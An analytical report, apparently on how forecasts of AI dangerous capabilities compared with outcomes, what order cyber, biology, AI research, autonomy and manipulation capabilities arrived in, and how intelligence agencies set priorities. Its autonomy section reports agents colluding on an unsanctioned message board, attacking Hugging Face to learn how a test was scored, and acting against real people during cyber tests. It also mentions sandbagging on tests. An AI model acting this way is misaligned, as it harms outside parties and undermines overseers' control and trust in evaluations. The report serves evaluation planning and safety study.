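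AI Digest's write-up from May 2025 disagrees with this account on both starting levels, giving medium for cyber security and low for CBRN. Epoch AI's levels are almost certainly right, because AI Digest asked forecasters whether cyber security would reach "Medium or higher" and CBRN "High or higher". If cyber security had started at medium, the answer to the first question would already have been yes.

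The other disagreement is about whether the CBRN question could be resolved. AI Digest expected to leave it unresolved because OpenAI's new framework of April 2025 tracked only biological and chemical capabilities. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was in charge of the final decisions, according to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The final answer was yes, as Epoch AI reports. But somebody had to judge that OpenAI's later models met the old definition, and another judge could reasonably have left the question open.

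Whether the forecasts look good depends on whether the CBRN question is counted. The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The median forecasts score 0.16 for cyber security, 0.12 for autonomy and 0.49 for CBRN. The average is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Without the CBRN question, the average is 0.14, which is clearly better than 0.25.

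Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated how much models could help non-experts create CBRN threats. A higher risk rating from OpenAI is weak evidence for this, because OpenAI sometimes treats a model as over a threshold when it merely can't rule this out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster sees a 15% chance that a model will give novices dangerous help, and a 25% chance that it won't but OpenAI will raise the rating as a precaution. The chance of a higher rating is then 40%. If the rating rises, the chance that the model gives such help increases from 15% to 15/40, or about 38%.

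Someone who answered 30% may therefore have judged the biology correctly but misjudged how cautious OpenAI would be. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its tests showed its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. That statement covered o3 and o4-mini, both of which were available to the novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues that found no significant uplift. Neither the trial result nor the rating of OpenAI's later models settles whether those later models gave more help.

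### A virology score that came years early

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey on biological risk has a clearer result because it included a question about a particular test score. The paper reporting it, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, describes the participants as 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at think tanks. More than three-quarters had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work.

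Participants estimated when AI might gain each of thirteen capabilities and how each would change the risk of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028. One capability was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median respondent expected this after 2030. When the institute and the research organisation SecureBio tested real teams for comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the best team by April 2025. Models had probably also reached a second capability on the list, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

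In the earlier survey, the median expert expected the risk of such an epidemic to be five times as high if a model matched virologists on the virology test. By the time Parry and colleagues ran their survey, o3 had done so, but the median risk estimate was no higher than the earlier survey's baseline. This suggests that people may attach less importance to a test score once a model has reached it than they expected to. However, the two surveys had different participants and asked slightly different questions, so the comparison doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent.

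### Novices in a real laboratory

Parry and colleagues also asked their 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome of Hong and colleagues' trial at Active Site, a non-profit research group. Novices in the trial received goals but no instructions for reaching them. They had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The AI developers' safety filters were off. The main measure was the share of novices who completed all three core tasks.

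| Source of the figures | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Assumptions in the trial's plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. The groups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. But when Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers, the order stayed the same in more than three-quarters of the samples.

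Much of the error came from overestimating how well novices would do without AI. If the respondents had known that 6.6% of the internet-only group would succeed, and had still expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, they would have predicted about 15% with AI. So about 12 points of their 22-point error came from overestimating novices, and about 10 from overestimating the models. For the virologists, the same calculation gives about 31 points for novices and fewer than 4 for the models. People who do a job every day may forget how hard it is for a beginner. But the virologists predicted the smallest relative benefit from AI, which fits the trial's later pooled estimates better than the superforecasters' prediction that AI would double the success rate.

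The trial is stronger evidence against the predicted success rate than against the predicted ratio. At the predicted rate of 27%, about 21 of the 77 people with AI would have finished. Only four did, which is far too few to attribute to chance. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied success on the core tasks by 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35, and the predicted ratio of 2.25 is just inside that range.

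The group with AI also did better on most of the separate tasks. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, 69% of that group succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% of the group without AI, and 18% produced a harmless virus, compared with 12%. At assembling DNA, 16% succeeded with AI and 18% without. The final figure counted only people who completed all three tasks, so modest gains on two of them could easily not show up in it.

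### Why scores and practical help differ

Novices got far more help from AI at a computer than in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with models outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. The models alone often scored higher still, so people failed to use some of the models' ability even when they only had to pass on an answer, and laboratory work gives them many more chances to do so.

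Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, while novices often can't. The models frequently gave wrong DNA sequences and materials. Novices with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than novices without it, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it's easier to learn to handle living cells by watching someone do it.

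The participants made a mistake similar to the forecasters'. Between the second and eighth weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it had. Forecasters who know a model mainly from its scores are in a similar position to the group without AI.

The trial may have underestimated what models can do for other users. For example, four in ten participants with AI never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by one of the trial's authors, adds that outside developers may take months to build tools that make a model more useful. But Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who used the models more did better at growing cells, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped much.

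*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that novices are the wrong people to study, because help for experts matters more and comes first. Trained biologists could recognise bad advice, so they might benefit much more than the novices did. Neither the trial nor the forecasts of its result can show how much AI would help a well-trained team, so the result is no reason for an evaluator mainly worried about such teams to give biology a lower priority.

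### How far the pattern holds

Test scores have beaten forecasts on MATH, MMLU, Cybench, OSWorld and the virology test, but forecasts for RE-Bench were almost exactly right and those for SWE-bench were slightly too high. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* also overestimated progress. The group's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimates that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the predicted pace.

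Forecasts seem most likely to be too low when a benchmark is new or scores are still far from the maximum. MATH fit this description, as did FrontierMath before o3. SWE-bench was much closer to its practical limit, since all the models Epoch AI had run on it had together solved only 87% of the problems. This is a tentative explanation for a handful of cases, and it doesn't explain why recognition of altered images improved more slowly than forecasters expected in 2022.

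The evidence that forecasters overrate practical help is weaker, since it comes from one trial with 153 people. But people seem to make the same mistake about experiments in general. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) covers 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects. In the 66 projects with results, forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average. Forecasters of the Active Site trial may therefore have overrated the AI for the same reason that people overrate a new teaching method or a reminder letter.

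The 2025 survey's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. Customers evidently found the models useful sooner than these rather bullish forecasters expected. Most of those customers could probably judge the output in their own line of work, which the novices in the laboratory couldn't do. So forecasters may overrate AI's usefulness to unskilled people attempting difficult physical tasks, but not its practical value in general.

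### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey for 2026 and closed it on 25 January, but its questions run to the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) as a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. One LEAP forecast already has an interim result.

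*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey that asked for forecasts of METR's "time horizon", which measures how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's work, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Over four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year had happened within three weeks.

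In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, chose ten tasks and forecast whether AI would manage each by the end of the year. She gave it about an 80% chance on each of five easier tasks and about 20% on each of five harder ones, which implies success on about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she judged that by 13 August AI had managed two of the easier tasks and probably a third. It had also arguably managed one of the harder tasks, a publishable mathematics paper, though people disagreed about whether AI could write up its own results well enough.

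Cotra estimates that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. It was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics but roughly on schedule for organising a children's party or a wedding. This fits the idea that forecasters are more likely to underestimate AI progress on neat, checkable tasks than on tasks like a wedding, which involves coordinating caterers, guests and a budget. But she made the judgements herself, with help from two AI models, and chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify.

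After learning the 2025 result of the Active Site trial, Parry and colleagues' respondents also forecast the results of repeating it with newer models. Their median forecast for the success rate with AI was 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. Half of the 2026 forecasts were between 6% and 7.5%, but the respondents had all just seen the same result, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. In a group of 77, each success adds 1.3 percentage points, so two chance successes could move the result outside that range.

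### Warning signs during training

Another approach is to look inside a model for signs that it is about to gain an ability. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 very small language models with identical settings but different random starting points. He wanted to predict when each would learn to continue a pattern that had appeared earlier in a text. This ability depends on a simpler one, the ability of part of the model to look back at the previous word.

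The order in which the models developed the simpler ability predicted the order in which they developed the full one, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The simpler ability appeared a median of 975 training steps earlier, about 15% of the training run. Falling error rates during training predicted the order equally well, but only 50 steps ahead. Howe then fixed his rule before testing it on new models with different settings or a different artificial language. His predicted ranges contained the true time in 19 of 20 cases. When he changed the speed of learning, the fixed number of steps no longer worked, so he switched to a proportional rule, which worked in all five cases.

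He also trained models that could never gain the full ability, to test his rule for false alarms. It raised none in the first artificial language. In another language, where looking back at the previous word was useful in itself, it raised a false alarm for each of the ten models. He solved this by also requiring early signs of the ability in the model's behaviour.

Evaluators can't yet use this work to predict which dangerous capability will appear first in a frontier model. Howe predicted a single ability with a known precursor, and nobody knows the equivalent internal precursors for most dangerous capabilities. Developers also usually train a frontier model only once, so they don't have 30 similar runs to calibrate the rule or blocked runs to measure false alarms. Even if the method worked, the proportional rule would raise the alarm only around day 76 for an ability that appeared on day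 90 of training. Two weeks might be enough to schedule an existing test or pause the run, but not to build a new test like Zero Energy.

### How much weight to give a forecast

Forecasts of test scores are good enough to help plan when to build the next test, if the evaluator allows for large errors in both directions. Suppose forecasters expect models to outgrow a test 12 months from now. If progress is 50% faster than they expect, as at the top of Cotra's range, models will outgrow it in 8 months. If progress is at 65% of the expected pace, as with *AI 2027*, that will take about 18 months. If the test takes five months to build, starting now, it would be useful for 3 to 13 months. A test that comes too late is usually worse than one that comes too early, so it makes sense to plan for the shorter period and update the forecast after every major model release.

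A forecast is a poor reason to skip a test that requires few resources. An evaluator who trusted the median forecast for virology might have put off the test until 2030 and missed a result that a few hours of computing could have provided in April 2025. Forecasts are more useful when a test requires a lot of resources or doesn't exist yet.

Evaluators should treat a high test score as a reason to run a trial of how much the model helps people in practice, not as a substitute for one. Models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, so METR suggests running large trials about every six months. Evaluators who use forecasts of uplift to estimate expected harm should lower the estimates somewhat for untrained people until there is a recent trial for the threat in question. No similar evidence supports lowering them for experts.

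DellaVigna and Vivalt found that expertise in a field didn't make people more accurate about its experiments, and that more confident people were less accurate. The average forecast was still quite a good guide to the actual effect. Averaging many forecasts is therefore better than following the most senior or most certain specialist, though specialists are still needed to say which steps of an attack are difficult. Evaluators should also ask separately how many people would succeed without AI, since the virologists' answers to that question account for most of their error.

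Evaluators can also use forecasts to estimate the value of a test before running it, by asking people how each possible result would change their minds. Parry and colleagues did this for a repeat of the novice trial. If 25% of people with AI succeeded and 5% of those without, the median estimate of the yearly risk of a major outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. When respondents learned the real result of the 2025 trial, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of the 65 who answered again didn't change theirs. People can misjudge how they will react, as the virology score suggests, so an evaluator should ask them again once the result is known.

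## The order in which dangerous capabilities arrived

Forecasts of single benchmarks help an evaluator decide when a test must be ready, but they are little help in predicting which capability will become dangerous first. Three lists published in 2023 and 2024 can be read as early forecasts of that order. Enough has happened since then to check these lists in five areas: cyber attack, automated AI research, agents acting on their own, biology and manipulation.

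### What the early lists implied

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) listed nine dangerous capabilities in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*: cyber offence, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (such as a model knowing whether it is being tested) and self-proliferation (escaping, earning money and running copies of itself). They said the list was not exhaustive and gave no dates or order. They expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several capabilities, and noted that users or hired workers could sometimes supply a missing one.

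The capabilities on the list were well chosen, since cyber offence, AI development and long-horizon planning all became serious concerns. But the list gave evaluators in 2023 no reason to build a cyber test before a test of political strategy.

OpenAI's December 2023 framework had four categories (cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy), each with levels from low to critical. OpenAI wrote that capabilities in different domains wouldn't necessarily improve at the same rate, and didn't predict which would improve fastest. But the levels within each category amount to a rough forecast. In CBRN weapons, a model would help experts before it helped people with basic training. The novice laboratory trial couldn't test this claim. In autonomy, a model would do significant work on a company's AI code before it could survive and copy itself on the internet, or do AI research without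 human help.

According to OpenAI's system cards, persuasion was the first of the four categories to reach a medium rating, narrowly, with GPT-4o in August 2024. CBRN followed with o1-preview in September, autonomy with o3-mini in January 2025, and cyber security with the deep research agent in February 2025. An evaluator who had set priorities by this order would have tested cyber security last, yet about 19 months later OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating in that category.

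The comparison is imperfect because the definition of "Critical" changed in between. In 2023, one way to reach it was to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects". OpenAI now requires this only for many hardened, real-world critical systems, which is an easier standard to meet. The other route, a novel attack on hardened targets, has barely changed.

Karnofsky's December 2024 list comes closest to a forecast, because he included only capabilities that might emerge relatively soon. He proposed six: helping a novice make a chemical or biological weapon, helping a state programme make advanced ones, much cheaper professional persuasion, state-level cyber operations, much faster discovery of software flaws, and automated AI research. He didn't rank the six by date, but some of his reasoning implies an order. He expected AI research to be automated before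 research in other fields, partly because AI experiments give fast feedback and need little physical presence. He also thought that finding software flaws "arguably plays to the strengths" of language models, and that a model might excel at this before it was good at cyber operations in general.

Both cyber capabilities were on his list, although he thought the case that they could cause very high damage was weaker than for some of the others. He put planning, coordination between AI systems and evasion of oversight on a separate list of further possibilities, and these turned out to be close to what went wrong in the summer of 2026.

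### Cyber attack

The timing of cyber attack capabilities is the best documented, because the UK's AI Security Institute has tested models for them since 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, grades tasks by the experience a person would need. Models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025. In 2025, the institute tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience. In early 2023, models could finish only tasks that take an expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025, they could finish tasks that take an expert over an hour. The length of task they could finish doubled roughly every eight months.

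Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the institute shortened its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7, measured from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Over 18 months, doubling every eight months makes the tasks about 4.8 times as long, while doubling every 4.7 months makes them about 14 times as long. A team using the older figure to plan a test 18 months ahead would have chosen tasks that were much too short. The next models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then surpassed even the newer trend.

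Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, the model finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. It failed on a second simulation, of industrial systems, although it got stuck in the ordinary office network and never reached the industrial part. The Decoder reported that a later version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and became the first model to complete both simulations.

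GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded against the hardened Zero Energy network in November. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team had expected the range to withstand attacks for much longer. Constantin reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen before in its ranges. The typical cost of a successful run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with its successor.

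Besides the disabled safeguards and the set-up error, the models were helped by the lack of a security team watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test doesn't show that someone with the public version could break into a real company. The absence of defenders may matter a lot, because evading detection is much more important on a network with a good security team than on one nobody is watching. When Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%, but the score for evading detection only rose from 51% to 52%.

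In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in an espionage campaign that September. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Human operators chose the targets and made the important decisions, which made the campaign possible seven months before any model had completed even the institute's easier network. Testing only whether a model can carry out an attack alone would have missed this danger.

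### Automated AI research

By the end of 2025, the best AI systems had narrowly passed the human experts' baseline on RE-Bench, the set of AI research problems in the AI Digest survey. Stronger evidence has since come from OpenAI's records of its own work. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the company's agents were producing more than three days of research output for each day its human researchers worked. OpenAI's chief scientist warned at the same time that the acceleration was creating new dangers, and called for companies to slow down voluntarily.

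Output is a poor measure of progress if much of it consists of experiments nobody would have bothered to run by hand. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, separates how much researchers use agents from what the agents achieve. The most useful figures are estimates of how often agents finish a research task without human help, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports:

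| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. But researchers chose which tasks to give the agents. The success rates overstate what agents could do with the rest of the work if researchers hand over only what they expect an agent to manage, and understate progress if researchers hand over harder tasks as agents improve.

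Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. A company can therefore automate much of its research and still need people at several points. This may be why Anthropic judged its Mythos 5.2 model below its threshold for automated research.

### Agents acting outside their task

In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute reported that models had become more capable of acting autonomously. Their success rate on simplified tests of self-replication had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, and their success rate on software tasks that take a person at least an hour had risen from under 5% to over 40%. But the institute had found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves or deliberately failing tests.

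The reassurance about behaviour was out of date by July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

On 28 July, the AI Security Institute had a similar incident of its own while comparing a new cyber range with an older one, using seven models and 122 runs in total. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that in ten of those runs, or about 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest.

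The AI Security Institute had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its work about two months later, with live monitoring of each run and tighter limits on internet access. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the incident as one of several across the sector.

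Agents that were good at hacking went outside a test's boundaries to do well on it. This falls short of the self-replication that OpenAI and Shevlane and colleagues had feared, and nobody has reported that the agents copied themselves elsewhere or kept themselves running. But the harm reached the outside world when OpenAI's framework of April 2025 had no threshold for autonomy.

### Biology

In biology, models reached expert level on written questions before they could write workable laboratory protocols. The AI Security Institute wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on which people with doctorates averaged 38%. A model first beat that score at the beginning of 2024. By late 2025, the best models exceeded it by up to 60%, which would mean a score of about 61%. Models began to write workable protocols in late 2024, and the institute confirmed in a laboratory that some of them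 worked. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had matched the virologists it was compared with.

The evidence that AI helps novices is weaker and depends on the task. When the institute asked non-experts to write a protocol for recovering a virus, those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, with a plausible range from 2.8 to 7.9. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded (an invented figure), this would imply about 54% with AI. But writing a protocol involves no laboratory work, and Hong and colleagues found no significant uplift in the laboratory. In 2025, models could find the genetic sequences for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, but still struggled to complete the design from start to finish.

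Developers adopted precautionary safeguards without waiting for a clear laboratory result, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. There is still no publicly known biological attack in which a model played an important part.

### Manipulation

Persuasion is easy to test on a small scale. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 people debated either another person or the model. GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human opponent when it knew nothing about the participant. When it had a few personal details, the odds that participants moved towards its position were about 81% higher than with a human opponent. The human opponents were ordinary people, so this doesn't show that the model could beat a professional campaigner.

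A much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts made it up to 27% more so. Both had a larger effect than tailoring messages to the individual or using a larger model, and both tended to make the model's claims less accurate. Evaluators should therefore be careful about testing only the standard version, because an actor who can train a model could make it considerably more persuasive.

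People were using models for political manipulation well before these studies came out. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations, though none seemed to have gained much of an audience through OpenAI's products. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models were becoming more persuasive and that more people were using AI to research political issues. Neither finding shows that a model has changed an election result, which is the harm evaluators fear most.

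### Three dates for each capability

"Arrived" can mean that a model did well on a demanding test, that a developer treated the model as over a threshold, or that the capability appeared in a real event. These can happen years apart.

| Capability | First strong test result | Treated as over a threshold | First clear real event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Early 2024, above PhD level on open-ended questions | May 2025, by Anthropic as a precaution | None known |
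| Cyber attack | 2025, expert-level tasks | "High" by August 2026, "Critical" on 1 September 2026, both by OpenAI | September 2025, espionage campaign |
| Automated AI research | By the end of 2025, above the human baseline on RE-Bench | Not by Anthropic as of November 2026 | 2026, in OpenAI's records of its own research |
| Agents acting on their own | Mid-2025, over 40% on software tasks of an hour or more | No threshold in OpenAI's 2025 framework | July 2026, Hugging Face |
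| Manipulation | 2025, in a study of GPT-4, a model from 2023 | OpenAI dropped the category before rating any model "High" | By May 2024, covert influence operations |

Biology came first in test results and thresholds but last in real events. Manipulation was the first to turn up in real events, but no developer here has treated a model as over a serious threshold for it. Cyber attack came after biology in test results and thresholds but well before it in real events.

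The dates in the first column partly reflect when researchers tested for each capability. GPT-4 was about two years old when the debate study appeared, so it could persuade people long before the result was published. Evaluators also wrote good biology questions early because they were worried about biological weapons, which made an early date for biology more likely. The entries also require different levels of skill, since the biology result involved beating biologists with doctorates at written questions and the debate result involved beating ordinary people.

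The second column partly reflects how cautious each company was. Anthropic acted on biology as a precaution, while OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber security after strong results. If both companies had waited for equally good evidence, biology might not have come first.

The third column depends on whether anyone tries to cause harm. Criminals and governments attack computers every day, so a useful new tool soon appears in a real attack, but hardly anyone tries to start an epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected AI to raise the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. Even if that has happened, there would be a 97% chance of two years without one. An evaluator who initially considered the two figures equally likely would, after two quiet years, still give the higher one a 49.4% chance of being right. The empty space in the table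 is therefore almost no evidence that the biological threat is small.

### What might have predicted the order

One plausible explanation is that AI improves faster at tasks whose results a computer can check. A program can detect whether a model has broken into a practice server or whether a training method lowered the error rate, so developers can reward success many thousands of times. This fits the timing in cyber security, where progress sped up after reasoning models appeared in late 2024, and the results in mathematics, where Cotra found AI well ahead of her forecasts. It fits OpenAI's figures less well. A computer can check much of the code that runs finished models, by measuring its speed and comparing its output, yet agents succeeded at only 25% of that work. They did far better at monitoring training runs, which seems to depend more on judgement.

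Training data explains other cases better. Models learn from enormous amounts of text, including textbooks, scientific papers and political arguments, so it is unsurprising that they answered biology questions and debated well early on, before they could practise on real epidemics or elections. Far less text records what a skilled biologist notices while handling cells.

Developers also put most work into abilities that they or their customers will pay for. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that AI researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. Demand on that scale gives a company a strong reason to improve its models' programming, and a model that can find bugs for a customer can also find them for an attacker. In 2024, Karnofsky anticipated this incentive for AI research. But software is both profitable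 and easy to check automatically, so AI's rapid progress in it doesn't show whether profit or easy checking mattered more.

The need for physical work is probably the best-supported explanation for this order. The clearest real-world cases so far have all happened through computers. Better evidence comes from within biology, where models greatly improved the protocols novices wrote but gave novices no clear advantage in carrying out laboratory work. Both comparisons involved people with little training, so attackers' motives and choice of targets are less likely to explain the difference. Some doubt remains because the comparisons used different tasks and probably different models.

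These explanations suggest different next steps. If checkable feedback matters most, the evaluator should expect cyber tests to become too easy quickly and start on harder ones early. If physical work is the main obstacle, the evaluator should watch for better laboratory robots and for services that run experiments for customers, because either could remove the obstacle without the model improving.

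Five capabilities are too few to show which of four explanations is right. There are ten possible pairs that could have come first, so a worthless rule for predicting the pair would be right one time in ten. Testing four explanations against three columns gives twelve chances to find a match. If those chances were independent, at least one match would occur by luck 72% of the time. The real situation is worse in some ways, because several dates are missing and everyone proposing a rule already knows the outcome.

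Comparing skills within one domain can provide more cases. A cyber evaluator could divide its tests into skills with automatic feedback and skills without it, then record a prediction, before testing, of which group will improve faster over the next three models. Irregular found that exploiting flaws improved and evading detection did not, which suggests one such prediction. A biology team could do the same with written, computer-based and laboratory tasks. With 20 or 30 skills in each domain, a few rounds of testing would reveal more about what determines the order in which capabilities arrive than another list of broad threats.

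Until then, an evaluator can reasonably use these explanations to decide between two otherwise similar tests, but not to justify dropping a whole domain. A team that stopped testing cybersecurity in early 2025 because it was the last category to reach OpenAI's medium level would have had nothing ready when that category overtook the others.

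## How intelligence agencies set collection priorities

Like AI evaluators, intelligence agencies can't cover every threat, and they have long dropped low-ranked subjects, sometimes to their regret. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US agencies, covers migration, the drug trade, terrorism, the Arctic, space, cyber attacks, AI, quantum computing and weapons of mass destruction. The budget request for national intelligence in fiscal 2027 is $81.9 billion, according to ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026), but even that can't pay for watching everything. A satellite can't photograph two distant places at once, and an analyst who reads Korean can't easily take over a file in Hindi.

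Intelligence agencies call the officials who use their reports customers, and they turn these customers' priorities into orders to collect and analyse information through a process called tasking. Customers tend to ask for a lot because they give up nothing by asking, and the people being watched often hide what they are doing. An AI evaluator also has customers, such as developers, ministers and legislators, and a model may hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test. US agencies have been revising their tasking process for more than fifty years, and official inquiries have described several of its failures in detail.

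### The US priorities framework

President George W. Bush ordered the current system, the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, in February 2003. In *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities*, the Federation of American Scientists calls it perhaps the most important administrative tool for managing US intelligence.

ODNI's *Roles and Responsibilities for the National Intelligence Priorities Framework* (2007) describes an early version of the framework. Twice a year, the president's senior security advisers reviewed a list of topics and the president approved it. Officials then assigned priority levels to the countries and groups relevant to each topic and recorded these priorities in a matrix. Agencies had to link every collection order and every report they wrote to one of them. They also had to use the priorities to allocate staff and equipment, and to report how well they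 were covering them. ODNI's finance chief had to make sure the budget reflected the priorities.

Ranking countries and topics separately makes it easy to put a less urgent subject first, and a matrix avoids this. Suppose, with invented ratings from 1 (most urgent) to 5, that officials rate a hostile state 1, a friendly state 4, nuclear weapons 1 and trade policy 3. Averaging the country and topic ratings gives 2 for the hostile state's trade policy and 2.5 for the friendly state's nuclear programme, so the trade policy comes first. In a matrix, officials can rate the friendly state's nuclear programme 1 and everything else about that country 5.

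An AI evaluator could list capabilities down the side of a matrix and developers across the top, then rate the priority of each combination. A small company with a mediocre general model may deserve little attention overall, but its biology rating should be high if it has trained the model on data about viruses. A second matrix could pair capabilities with the actors who might use them, since a model that adds little to a state's cyber attacks might add a lot to a novice's.

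Later documents changed who decides, how often they review the list and how ODNI checks on the agencies:

| Document | Who sets the top priorities | Review | Check on the agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 directive | The president approves the topics | Every six months | Agencies report on their coverage |
| 2015 directive | The president and national security adviser give guidance | Published yearly, reviewed quarterly | Managers report yearly on what they shifted |
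| 2021 directive | The president and national security adviser | No fixed interval | ODNI reports yearly to the president |
| 2022 memorandum | The president, advised by senior officials | At least every two years | ODNI evaluates continually |

Under ODNI's 2015 directive, *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, managers had to recommend "areas for de-emphasis" as well as new priorities. This was a useful addition because if officials only add to a list, it soon stops showing what to do first. The January 2021 version kept that instruction and gave each topic a senior expert to settle competing recommendations about its priority. Collectors and analysts also had to use common codes so that staff could trace a priority to the resulting reports. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the 2021 version dropped its predecessor's references to limits on intercepting communications,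 but considered most of the other changes minor rewording.

President Biden replaced Bush's original order in July 2022. Under the White House's *National Security Memorandum on the President's Intelligence Priorities* (2022), the director of national intelligence can respond to a crisis by raising any item to "Priority 1" for up to 180 days at a time, after consulting the national security adviser. The time limit helps keep the top level small. If officials raised five items a year and never lowered them, 15 extra items would have top priority after three years. If each lapsed after 180 days, two or three would have it at any moment. The memorandum seems to allow repeated periods, though, so a director who kept renewing them could still end up with 15.

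### Earlier lists that didn't direct resources

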